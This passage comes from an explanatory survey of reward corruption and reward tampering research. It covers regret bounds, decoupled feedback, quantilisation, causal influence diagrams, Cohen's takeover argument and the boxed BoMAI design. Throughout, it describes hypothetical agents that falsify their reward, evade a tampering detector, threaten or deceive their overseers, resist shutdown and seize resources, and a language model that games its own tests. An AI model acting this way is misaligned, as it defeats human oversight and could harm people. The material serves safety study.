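| The sensor reverses every reward | 0 | 1 |

The robot receives the same information in both cases, so it behaves the same way. Suppose it spends $x$ of 100 steps in the shower. It earns $x$ if the sensor is accurate and $100 - x$ if the sensor reverses rewards. The best policy for each case earns 100, so the robot's regret is $100 - x$ or $x$, and the larger of these is at least 50. A robot that always stays in one place risks a regret of 100. Tossing a coin at every step limits the expected regret to 50, and no learning method can improve on that.

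Everitt and colleagues proved a general version. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then for every policy $\pi$

$$\text{Reg}(\mathcal M,\pi,t) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi'} \text{Reg}(\mathcal M,\pi',t)$$

Every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each environment with another in which the true reward is $1-\dot R(s)$ and the corruption function cancels this change, so the agent observes the same rewards in both. Its true rewards in the two environments add up to 1 at each step, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other.

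Everitt and colleagues do not find the theorem surprising, because if corruption can take any form, the observed reward contains no information about the true one. Designers therefore have to state how they think the two are related. Skalse, Howe and colleagues later reached a negative result in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. They call an imperfect reward function ungameable if increasing its expected total can never reduce the expected true total, and they found that reward functions usually do not meet this very strong condition.

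### Limiting the corruption is not enough

Assuming that the observed reward is always close to the true one would rule out the shower and CoastRunners examples, where the observed reward is high and the true reward is little or nothing. Everitt and colleagues instead limit the number of corrupt states. The designers know that some states are safe, such as those in which the robot is back in the laboratory, and at most $q$ of the remaining, risky states are corrupt.

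They also make the environment easy. The agent can reach every state and stay there, and good states are plentiful. For any threshold $\delta$, at most a share $\delta$ of the risky states have a true reward below $\delta$. For example, at least half of the risky states must have a true reward of 1/2 or more.

A Bayesian agent can still fail under these conditions, whether it maximises expected observed reward or treats observed rewards as evidence and maximises expected true reward. The table gives an example with four risky states, at most two of which are corrupt.

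| State | Observed reward | True reward if no state is corrupt | True reward if states 1 and 4 are corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

The first agent settles in state 4, and so does the second if it considers accurate rewards more likely than corrupt ones. If states 1 and 4 are corrupt, both agents lose 0.75 per step compared with an agent that knows the truth. With $n$ risky states, the loss can reach $1 - 1/n$. A different prior might lead the second agent to prefer another state, but a different pattern of corruption would make that state the worst.

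This result qualifies the hope behind several value-learning proposals that an agent will be safe if it treats reward as evidence. Everitt and colleagues call the approach "no magic bullet". However, the result concerns the worst case. The second agent does as well as possible on average over the environments it considers possible, but fails badly in one it considered less likely.

### Decoupled feedback

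Safe states do not help these agents because an ordinary reinforcement learner learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing the robot observes in the laboratory can contradict a faulty reading in the shower. Feedback is decoupled if the agent can learn about the reward of one state while it is in another. For example, while the robot is in the kitchen, a person could tell it that standing in the shower is worthless.

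Everitt and colleagues write $\hat R_s(s')$ for the reward of state $s'$ as reported to an agent in state $s$. Suppose again that the robot sees a reward of 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower, and knows that at most one of the two is corrupt.

| Type of feedback | Reports in the kitchen | Reports in the shower | True rewards still possible (kitchen, shower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Kitchen 0 | Shower 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
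| Decoupled | Kitchen 0, shower 1 | Kitchen 0, shower 1 | (0, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, any answer other than (0, 1) would mean that the reports in both places were wrong, which the robot has ruled out.

When reports disagree, the agent can take a majority vote. If feedback in the shower rates showering at 1, but feedback in the kitchen and the hall rates it at 0, and at most one place is corrupt, the true reward is 0. In general, an agent can learn a state's true reward if it receives reports about that state from a safe place or from more than $2q$ places. Everitt and colleagues proved that if every state meets this condition, the agent can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time. The second Bayesian agent's average regret per step then falls to zero.

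The bound on the learning time has little practical use. For an agent with five actions on a five-by-five grid, it comes to about $8 \times 10^{16}$ steps. The bound is so large because the proof relies on an agent that wanders at random until it has seen every report in every place, and a sensible agent would need far less time.

The theorem also requires the errors to depend on where the agent is, not on what it is asking about. This assumption fits a faulty sensor. But a supervisor who wrongly believes that robots should take long showers will give the same wrong answer wherever the agent is, so putting the answers to a vote can't correct the error.

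### Ratings, demonstrations and stories

How well feedback can be cross-checked depends on which states it describes.

| Feedback | States it describes | Decoupled? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, or a person's rating of the current situation | Only the current one | No |
| Demonstrations | Mostly those within easy reach of the current one | Partly |
| Stories | Any that a story can describe | Yes |
| A person's careful evaluation of a described situation | Any that the person is asked about | Yes |

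Human ratings can therefore reach the robot either in the situation being rated or elsewhere. A rating of what the robot is doing now passes through the same faulty sensor as any other reward, but the robot can receive an evaluation of a described situation while it is in the laboratory.

Researchers disagree about learning from demonstrations. Some argued that an agent that infers a person's goals from behaviour has no reason to corrupt its evidence. Others replied that the agent still depends on what it observes. Everitt and colleagues constructed an example that supports the second group. It can be pictured as a robot that moves between two rooms and sometimes lets a person steer.

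In the second room, the robot's camera always shows the person trying to keep it there, yet the robot ends up in the first room half the time. The person may want it to stay and succeed only half the time, or the camera may be faulty and the person may be trying to send it to the first room, succeeding half the time. The person's actions have no effect in the first room, so they provide no evidence there about which room the person prefers. If the robot considers a faulty camera less likely, it stays in the second room forever, even if the person wants it in the first. This example is more contrived than the shower example, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such agents may be less vulnerable than ordinary reinforcement learners.

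"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" recommends combining sources of information about values. People learn values from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents' judgements, and an error in one source may show up as a conflict with another.

### Decoupled approval in neural networks

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, adapted the idea to neural networks. A supervisor approves or disapproves of an action, taking its long-term consequences into account. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other.

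Suppose the supervisor gives work an approval of 1 and pressing a certain button an approval of 0, but pressing the button adds 100 to the next feedback. An agent that requests feedback on the action it takes will observe 1 for working and 100 for pressing, so it learns to press. If the agent instead requests feedback on an independently chosen action and presses the button half the time, the button adds 50 on average to the feedback on both actions. The agent then observes an average of 51 for working and 50 for pressing, which preserves the true difference. Uesato and colleagues proved that corruption of this kind leaves the average learning update unchanged.

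They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the feedback, so the agent can falsify the feedback by moving the blocks.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
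| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true rewards that it cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The detector caught every episode of tampering by an ordinary agent, but an agent trained against it learned to shift each block a little at a time and often escaped detection. Most of the reduction in tampering came from replacing reward with approval and training the agent to maximise only the approval of its next action, which gives it no reason to prepare for later tampering. Decoupling reduced tampering further, from 18% to 6%, the same rate as for the agent that had nothing to gain from moving the blocks.

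The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the simulated supervisor was far better informed than most people would be. A human supervisor would also have to judge actions that the agent never carries out. The proof assumes that tampering affects feedback on all actions equally, and Uesato and colleagues concede that this assumption is too strong for many real settings. An action could raise only the feedback about itself, for instance by persuading the supervisor that it is good.

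*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method for language models. An overseer scores each step by how useful it expects the step to be, without seeing the results, and the model learns only from that immediate score. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivially easy to pass, but with MONA it did not. The method does not prevent flattery, because the model can still raise its score by misleading the overseer about the current step.

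### What if no state is known to be safe?

A safe laboratory is useful only if the robot can tell when it is inside. In their 2017 model, Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent always knows its state, and they leave open what happens if the state is hidden or the signal reporting it is corrupt. They also assume that the corruption function never changes, which may not hold for an agent that builds itself a delusion box.

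*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) removes the need for known safe states. It assumes that true rewards change gradually, so two states can differ in reward by no more than the distance between them. Corrupt states stand out because they break this rule more than any accurate state does. The algorithm ranks states by how badly they break the rule and removes the worst until no violations remain. A learning agent can then replace the suspect rewards with low estimates based on the accurate states.

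In one test, the true reward on a five-by-five grid rose from 6 to 10 towards a goal, but two corners with a true reward of 6 displayed 11. An ordinary agent went to one of these corners and collected a total true reward of 48. The agent with the detection algorithm collected 64, as much as an agent that saw the true rewards, but needed about 1.8 times as many episodes to learn.

The designers no longer need to know a safe state, but they must know how quickly the true reward can change. The method also relies on errors being isolated. If a fault raised the rewards across a whole region by a similar amount, most of the corrupt states would have rewards consistent with those of their neighbours.

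### Quantilisation

Agents often cannot get feedback rich enough to cross-check, in which case designers can make them optimise less hard. Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed quantilisation, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution over actions, such as those a human would be likely to take. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top share, for example the top 10%.

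Choosing from the top 10% makes no action more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the base distribution, even if the designers cannot identify the harmful actions. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. An apple picked at random is very likely to be safe, but a hard search for an extreme apple might select the rotten one.

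Everitt and colleagues apply the idea to states. Their agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, and stays there. Suppose that there are $n$ states, of which at most $q$ are corrupt, and that good states are as plentiful as in the easy environments. At least $(1-\delta)n$ states then pass the threshold. In the worst case, $q$ of these are worthless and the rest have a true reward of exactly $\delta$, so the agent can expect at least

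$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{q}{(1-\delta)n}\right)$$

per step. A higher threshold raises the reward of the honest states but leaves fewer of them to dilute the corrupt ones. The best compromise is $\delta = 1-\sqrt{q/n}$, which limits the average regret to

$$1 - \left(1-\sqrt{q/n}\right)^2$$

If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97. At least 32 states pass it and at most one of them is corrupt, so the regret is at most about 0.06 per step. The two Bayesian agents can have a regret of nearly 1 per step under the same conditions.

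Other kinds of randomness do not give this protection. Many learning programs occasionally take a random action, but if most actions lead to the corrupt state, a random one usually will too. A quantiliser chooses among states, so it doesn't matter how many ways there are to reach each one.

### Simulations

Everitt and colleagues tested the idea in AIXIjs, on a five-by-five grid with one, two or four goal tiles. Each goal has a true reward of 0.9. One corrupt tile displays a reward of 1 but is worth 0, and all other tiles are worth 0.1. They compared quantilisers with two versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term value of each action. The first version takes a random action 10% of the time, and the second, called softmax, chooses actions with higher estimates more often. The table gives the average true reward per step after a million steps, over 100 runs. The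 last row is calculated from the definition of a quantiliser.

| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, $\delta = 0.2$ | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, $\delta = 0.5$ | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, $\delta = 0.8$ | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Quantiliser, expected value | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

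Q-learning observed an average reward of about 0.92 because it spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilisers did much better with two or four goals, but their results varied widely between runs. A quantiliser that happens to choose the corrupt tile stays there for good.

The results with one goal are puzzling. All three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so the quantilisers choose among the same tiles, namely the goals and the corrupt one. With one goal, each quantiliser should therefore choose correctly half the time and average 0.45. Two of the three averaged far less, which chance cannot plausibly explain, and the paper gives no reason. The experiment supports quantilisation when good options outnumber corrupt ones, but provides little evidence about how it performs when they do not.

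### When quantilisation helps

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilisation on harder tasks with human demonstrations. The tasks were a simulated hopping robot, a car that had to climb a hill, and a pinball game. The robot was rewarded for leaning forward, although its designer wanted it to move forward and stay upright. The quantilisers imitated only the demonstrations with the highest stated reward. In all three tasks, they outperformed agents that maximised the stated reward, but in the car and pinball tasks they did somewhat worse than agents that imitated all the demonstrations.

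Carey also proved that quantilisation gives the best guarantee only if there is a limit to how far the stated reward can underestimate true performance. Of the three tasks, only pinball met this condition, but quantilisation did best with the hopping robot, so the guarantee was a poor guide to where the method worked.

Most real tasks also do not let an agent collect high rewards by staying in one state. Everitt and colleagues give a version that chooses among whole policies and ensures these policies draw their rewards from different states. Its guarantee is often weak, and it must evaluate every possible policy, so they offer it for theoretical purposes only. An Alignment Forum essay, *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, later gave an efficient algorithm for a version closer to Taylor's, which limits the expected cost relative to a reference distribution.

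A quantiliser's safety also depends on people not changing its settings. *Embedded Agency* warns that choosing from a smaller top share will seem to improve performance while the risk grows, possibly until a sudden failure. The agent may also abandon the method when it modifies itself or builds a successor, because quantilisers have no special reason to preserve it.

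## Reward tampering: tracing the incentive through cause and effect

A quantiliser limits the damage that a wrong reward signal can do, but it still ranks actions by that signal. Everitt, Hutter and their co-authors also looked for designs in which an agent would gain nothing by falsifying its reward, however hard it searched. They therefore needed a way to identify which parts of the world an agent has a reason to change.

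Their 2018 report begins with a measure of what can go wrong. Let $u$ be the utility function that an agent maximises and $\dot u$ that of the person who built it, with both on a common scale. Everitt and Hutter define the agent's misalignment $M$ as the average gap between the two, taken over the histories that the agent's own behaviour produces:

$$M = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\dot u - u|\,\big]$$

They then prove a simple bound:

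$$\mathbb{E}[\dot u] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[u] - M$$

If an agent achieves 0.9 by its own standard and $M$ is 0.2, its designer gets at least 0.7 and may get much more. Everitt and Hutter thought that most AI systems of the time had crude goals that would be harmful if pursued to the extreme, but that the systems were still useful because they were too limited to do so. Because $M$ is an average over what the agent actually brings about, a flaw in the agent's goal may add little to $M$ until the agent can exploit it.

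### Where the reward comes from

The report sorts failures by the source of the reward. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Source of the reward | How it works | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A preprogrammed function | Designers write the function before launch and do not correct it afterwards | A surveillance system that earns reward for low crime short-circuits its cameras. A factory robot puts up coloured tape that makes an unfinished job look finished to the reward function. |
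| A person | Someone awards each reward, for instance with a remote control | A household robot threatens to break its owner's vinyl records unless it gets full reward. A robot with a reward button on its head bangs its head against a wall. |
| A function learned interactively | A program, the reward predictor, learns from a person's feedback while the agent acts | An AI that runs a city takes feedback through a website, finds that it can submit feedback itself, and approves its own actions. |

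Everitt and Hutter draw a graph of causes and effects to find such failures. For each element, they ask whether it could be misleading from the start and whether the agent could change it.

They conclude that direct human reward creates more problems than it solves. There is no reward function to misprogram, but the agent can threaten, drug or deceive the person giving the reward. They favour interactive learning because it lets people correct the reward function later. If an agent surrounds itself with fake observations, a person can report that things are going badly, and the reward predictor learns to stop rewarding those observations. This works only if the agent does not also falsify the person's reports.

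### How to read a causal influence diagram

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) replaced the report with a more exact treatment, which the journal *Synthese* published in 2021. It uses causal influence diagrams, which show an agent's decisions, the events those decisions may affect, and the rewards.

Take a robot that earns reward for bringing diamonds to a goal area. Its action $A_1$ affects the positions of the stones, $S_2$. The action may also affect $\Theta_2$, the settings of the program that calculates the reward. Both determine the next reward, $R_2$:

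$$\begin{array}{ccccc} & & S_2 & & \\ & \nearrow & & \searrow & \\ A_1 & & & & R_2 \\ & \searrow & & \nearrow & \\ & & \Theta_2 & & \end{array}$$

In published diagrams, decisions are squares, rewards are diamonds and everything else is a circle. Dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides.

To look for incentives, one follows the arrows from a decision to a reward, because the agent can gain only by influencing something on such a path. The positions of the stones lie on $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, the path the designers want the robot to use. But the program's settings lie on $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$, so the robot may also have a reason to change how its reward is calculated.

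Removing either arrow on the lower path would remove this incentive. Designers could try to remove $A_1 \to \Theta_2$ by isolating or encrypting the program, but Everitt and colleagues do not expect such defences to hold against ever more capable agents, so they look for ways to remove $\Theta_2 \to R_2$ instead.

A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may depend on another. For example, if the program already gave the maximum reward in every state, the robot would gain nothing by changing it.

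A second rule is that if something affects the reward only through the agent's own later decisions, the agent can gain only by making it more informative. For example, a weather forecast affects how wet someone gets only through her decision about whether to take an umbrella, so she gains from a more accurate forecast but not from one that always predicts sunshine.

### Function, feedback and inputs

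Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. Some versions of a Super Mario game contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves. An agent that used this bug to change how the game awards points would be tampering with the reward function. So would an agent that interfered with the feedback that trains the function, for instance by avoiding the person who would correct it. An agent that tampers with the inputs leaves the function alone but gives it false information about the world, much as people use virtual reality to give their own senses false information.

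The boat that circled for points in CoastRunners exploited a badly chosen reward, but it did not tamper with the scoring process. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) concludes that tampering, unlike a badly chosen reward, calls for a design in which the agent does not control its reward signal.

Whether an action counts as reward tampering or ordinary play depends on what the designers assume. In a simulated world, for example, moving onto a square that changes the reward is tampering only if someone has designated that square as part of the reward function.

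### Judging plans by the current reward function

In the main example of Everitt and colleagues, the robot can push both diamonds and rocks into the goal area. Its reward at each step is

$$R = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the area})$$

The designers want the settings to be 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but they start out reversed. If the robot walks across the user's square, the user corrects them. The robot can also switch either setting itself by stepping on a special tile. An ordinary reinforcement learner sets both to 1 and collects rocks as well as diamonds.

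The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 2007 while designing programs that can rewrite their own code. At step $k$, the agent scores all future states by the reward function in force at that step:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k) \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

A later change to the settings no longer raises the total that the agent is trying to maximise, so the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$ disappears. But a longer path may remain:

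$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$$

The new settings will determine the robot's next action, and that action affects the states the robot cares about now. The realistic agent from the group's work on self-modification takes this into account. It protects its reward function, so a robot built this way avoids both the user and the tiles and gathers rocks.

The alternative is the ignorant agent, which plans as if its current reward function would guide all its later actions. This removes the arrow $\Theta_2 \to A_2$, so the agent no longer has a reason to protect or change the settings. In the example, it walks across the user's square and then gathers diamonds, because the user stands on its direct route. It would not make a detour to get a correction, and it would have no reason to avoid a tile that happened to be in its way.

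The table applies this to a version with one diamond and one rock. It shows the reward per step once the robot has finished moving them.

| Agent | What it does | Reward it observes | Reward that people intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learner | Sets both values to 1 and collects both stones | 2 | 0 |
| Uses its current function and foresees its own changes | Avoids the user and collects the rock | 1 | −1 |
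| Uses its current function and ignores future changes | Passes the user and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

An agent that faithfully protects a wrong reward function does worse here than one that tampers.

The results depend on conditions that earlier work grouped together as modification-independence, and that Everitt and colleagues separate. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and it must score states of the world, not its own settings. If the agent foresees its own changes, the settings must also reveal nothing about the world. Otherwise the agent might alter them to learn something from the user's reaction.

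Designers may end up with either version without choosing it. Earlier analyses suggest that Q-learning ignores future changes, while some versions of SARSA, a related method that learns from the actions it actually takes, account for them. Everitt and Hutter also note that an agent can score possible futures by its current reward function only if it can simulate them separately from their rewards, and they knew of no way to do this in systems without an explicit model of the world.

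### Reward learning that the agent cannot steer

An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function also cannot prepare for them. If the user is about to ask for diamonds, the robot will still keep pushing rocks until the request comes. Everitt and colleagues' other approach bases the reward on something the agent's actions cannot influence.

One candidate is the user's actual preferences, which the agent does not know and must infer from the user's statements. No arrow leads from the agent's actions to the preferences, and the statements affect the reward only through the agent's later decisions. By the rule about information, the agent can therefore gain from influencing the statements only by making them more informative. In the example, a robot that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible.

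This incentive is usually welcome, but it could lead an agent to interrogate people by force. The design requires an accurate account of how people's preferences lead to their statements, including statements that someone has tampered with. The agent can't learn this account because it never observes the preferences, so the designers have to supply it. If they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

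Another candidate is the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. In the example, the policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The robot predicts that the user would then have asked for diamonds, so it collects diamonds. Its real actions cannot change what would have happened under the harmless policy.

To make this prediction, the agent must learn how people update the reward function, and those people must behave the same way in the real and imagined situations. The agent also ignores any correction that nobody would have made in the imagined situation. Suppose a user forbids a dangerous shortcut only after seeing the robot take it. If the harmless policy never takes the shortcut, the robot has no reason to obey the user's correction.

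Everitt and colleagues suggest combining these ideas. An agent could learn its reward function in a way it cannot steer, while ignoring any future changes to the learning process. If the learning went wrong, people could replace it with a fixed reward function, and the agent would have no reason to resist.

### Keeping the inputs honest

None of these designs helps if a sound reward function receives false information. In a second version of the example, the robot sees only nearby squares, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. It can add fake diamonds to this view, as if taping small pictures to its camera lens. The causal path runs from the action to the condition of the lens, then to the observation $O_2$, and then to the reward.

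Hibbard's proposal to score what the agent believes removes the last arrow, because the reward then depends on the agent's beliefs and no longer directly on the observation. But Everitt and colleagues found that changing the agent's model of the world can also change how its beliefs are encoded. One model might represent 90% confidence that a diamond is in the area as (0.9, 0.1), and its replacement might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would then encourage the opposite behaviour under the second. An agent that foresees this may protect its current model from retraining, whereas one that plans as if its model will never change has no incentive to influence it.

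The reward function must also be able to interpret the agent's beliefs, and those beliefs must keep track of the task. Keeping track of the real diamonds helps a model trained only to predict observations if the diamonds may come into view again. This may happen in the example because the robot's view clears when it tries to add a fifth fake diamond.

A different solution gives the reward function the whole record of actions and observations, so it can detect whether the robot has visited the tile with the fakes. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, a suitable reward function always exists, because it could reward only that policy. But designers who knew the policy could program it directly. A useful reward function would have to recognise success however the robot achieved it, and the proof does not show how to write one.

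### The box that displays a number

A causal influence diagram shows what actually affects what. But an agent acts on its beliefs about those effects, and it may be unsure which event in the world determines its reward. Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, wrote about this problem with Hutter and Michael Osborne in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (*AI Magazine*, 2022).

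In one thought experiment, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately reports how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. If the agent misbehaves, the usual explanation, that someone chose a bad measure, does not apply.

The agent has to learn what determines its reward. One hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and another is that it equals the number the camera sees. All past experience fits both. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It will receive a reward equal to the number on the paper, which refutes the hypothesis about the box. From then on, its best plan is to control what the camera sees.

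In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen set out six premises:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out regarding the camera hypothesis as far less plausible than the box hypothesis.
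4. It can test the two at little cost.
5. Its range of actions is rich enough that some plan would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. It can beat less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four premises give the agent a reason to run the test. Suppose honest work earns 0.7 per step, control of the camera would immediately earn 1 per step, and the agent gives up 1 unit of reward to run the test. An agent that gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 10% and plans 1,000 steps ahead expects to gain 0.1 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 30 by finding out. If it plans only five steps ahead, the expected gain is 0.15, which is less than the reward it would give up. If it gives the hypothesis a probability of one in a billion, it will not run the test at either horizon. Ring and Orseau had assumed that an agent was already confident that a delusion box existed, while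 the later argument explains why an agent would look for one.

The last two premises lead from tampering to catastrophe. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent would never stop trying to make its future reward more secure, because more energy can always reduce the risk from asteroids, cosmic rays or "meddling humans". The agent would therefore compete with people for all the energy on Earth, and if it won, they would have nothing left to live on. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) treats control of reward and the need for resources as separate motives for conflict, whereas in Cohen and Hutter's argument the agent needs resources because it wants to control its reward.

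### Objections to the premises

Against the first premise, one can object that a system might act well through trial and error, without any theory about its reward. Cohen accepts this for narrow tasks. But he describes an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out early in each game what brings success, and he expects many valuable jobs to require the same ability. (A more radical objection holds that trained systems do not pursue reward at all.)

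Cohen has designed a cautious agent that violates the second premise, so the premise does not hold for every possible agent. But he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it unless someone makes a special effort to prevent this.

The third premise depends most on the setting. A chess program could consider the hypothesis that it runs on a computer whose record of the game someone might alter, but this is far more complicated than "I get reward for winning", so Cohen thinks the program would never test it. An agent that works in the physical world already needs to model computers and cameras, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity.

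One of the interviewers suggested that designers could teach the agent the difference by holding up the paper themselves during training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as invalid. Cohen replied that a slightly longer version of the camera hypothesis would still fit, namely that the reward equals what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. He did not rule out that many such steps could make the hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider, and said he would like researchers to investigate this.

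The interviewers also asked why designers couldn't just tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen answered that he had seen no convincing way to turn such a sentence into a rule for choosing actions. Language models now act on written instructions, but his answer still partly applies, because developers use reward signals to train them to do so.

Cohen concedes that the fourth premise fails for agents with very few possible actions, and for short-sighted ones, because a test uses too much of the time they care about.

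The interviewers raised several doubts about the fifth premise:

- An agent might simply overwrite the memory cell that holds its reward and do nothing else. Cohen replied that people would notice and switch it off, so it would also have to secure the computer against them.
- Powerful groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agreed that this is hard, but pointed out that an agent could act through people whose trust it had won.
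- Other advanced AIs could stand guard. Cohen answered that if they too would seize their own reward given the chance, the strongest agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse.

One interviewer suggested giving a guard the goal of thwarting the other agent. Cohen thought this would be unstable, because any lasting advantage for either side would decide the contest.

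The sixth premise is hard to dispute, but the prediction that people would have no energy left assumes both that the agent would win a contest with them and that it would never consider its reward secure enough. Cohen replied to a similar doubt that an agent has no innate sense that using energy is bad, and would reduce the chance of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million if it could. This follows for an agent that maximises exactly over a very long future, but a real system that estimates value only roughly might not detect such a small difference.

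Replacing reward with another source of information does not necessarily avoid the argument. An inverse reinforcement learner might infer from people's behaviour that they act to bring about good results. But every action it has observed also caused a record of human behaviour to enter its computer, so it might instead conclude that people act to produce those records. It would then have a reason to take control of the computer and keep the records coming. Cohen thinks such agents might find the harmful hypothesis less plausible than a reward maximiser would.

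### A sealed room and a short horizon

Cohen encourages researchers to design agents that violate at least one of the premises. He prefers that developers train systems only to imitate people. He also sees promise in quantilisers but warns about extreme settings. A model of human behaviour may give an action a one-in-a-million chance merely because the action cannot be ruled out. A quantiliser that picks from the best trillionth of the distribution can then choose that action even if no human ever would.

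Three years before the *AI Magazine* paper, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposed BoMAI (boxed myopic artificial intelligence), a design that keeps the reward signal. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it displays text, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode has a fixed number of steps, and BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise the reward of the current episode.

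If the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer ends the episode and sets all remaining rewards to 0 before the door opens. This gives BoMAI a reason to keep the operator in the room, but a time limit ends every episode. The next episode starts only when an operator comes in and the door locks again.

BoMAI could gain reward from power over the outside world only if its actions could affect that world and, through it, a reward in the same episode. Its actions can reach the outside world only after the door opens, and by then all of that episode's rewards are final. BoMAI still learns from every earlier episode, although it maximizes reward only in the current one.

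Cohen and colleagues warn that a diagram with "nice" properties does not guarantee that the agent will behave nicely, because the agent must first come to believe what the diagram shows. BoMAI might suspect that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, not the number the operator typed. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process in the outside world that would later alter the memory. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit everything BoMAI has seen.

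They address this through the prior. Each of BoMAI's candidate models of the world can use unlimited memory between episodes, but only $\ell$ memory cells during an episode. The model's prior weight is proportional to

$$\beta^{\ell}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, ten extra memory cells reduce a model's weight by a factor of ten billion. A model can treat the outside world as frozen during an episode and update it afterwards, when memory use doesn't affect its weight. But if a model predicts that outside events will affect the current rewards, it has to calculate those events during the episode, which should take more memory.

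### What the theorem guarantees and what it costs

Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode have caused. BoMAI always plans with the model it considers most probable. The theorem is

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\big(\text{from some episode onwards, BoMAI's model is always benign}\big) = 1$$

The proof has three steps. BoMAI's most probable model eventually predicts the results of BoMAI's own behaviour almost perfectly. By assumption, any model that is this accurate but not benign needs more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate one. As the memory penalty increases, the chance that these non-benign models keep becoming the most probable falls towards zero.

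The argument depends mainly on the assumption in the second step, which nobody has proved. Cohen and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning programs, where the better programs used more memory in larger environments. This falls far short of showing that every dangerous model of the world needs more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer.

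BoMAI learns partly from a human mentor, who chooses all the actions in an episode when BoMAI expects to gain enough information from this. The probability that the mentor controls an episode falls to zero over time, and Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better, though the theorem does not guarantee this.

Both guarantees hold only in the limit, so the safety theorem does not establish when BoMAI's model will become benign, and it provides no protection before then. BoMAI also cannot run on a real computer, because it has to consider models detailed enough to simulate the whole world. A practical version would need a room from which no information could escape and a secure time limit. Cohen points out in the Hear This Idea interview that an agent with a one-hour horizon might try to break the clock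 that ends the hour.

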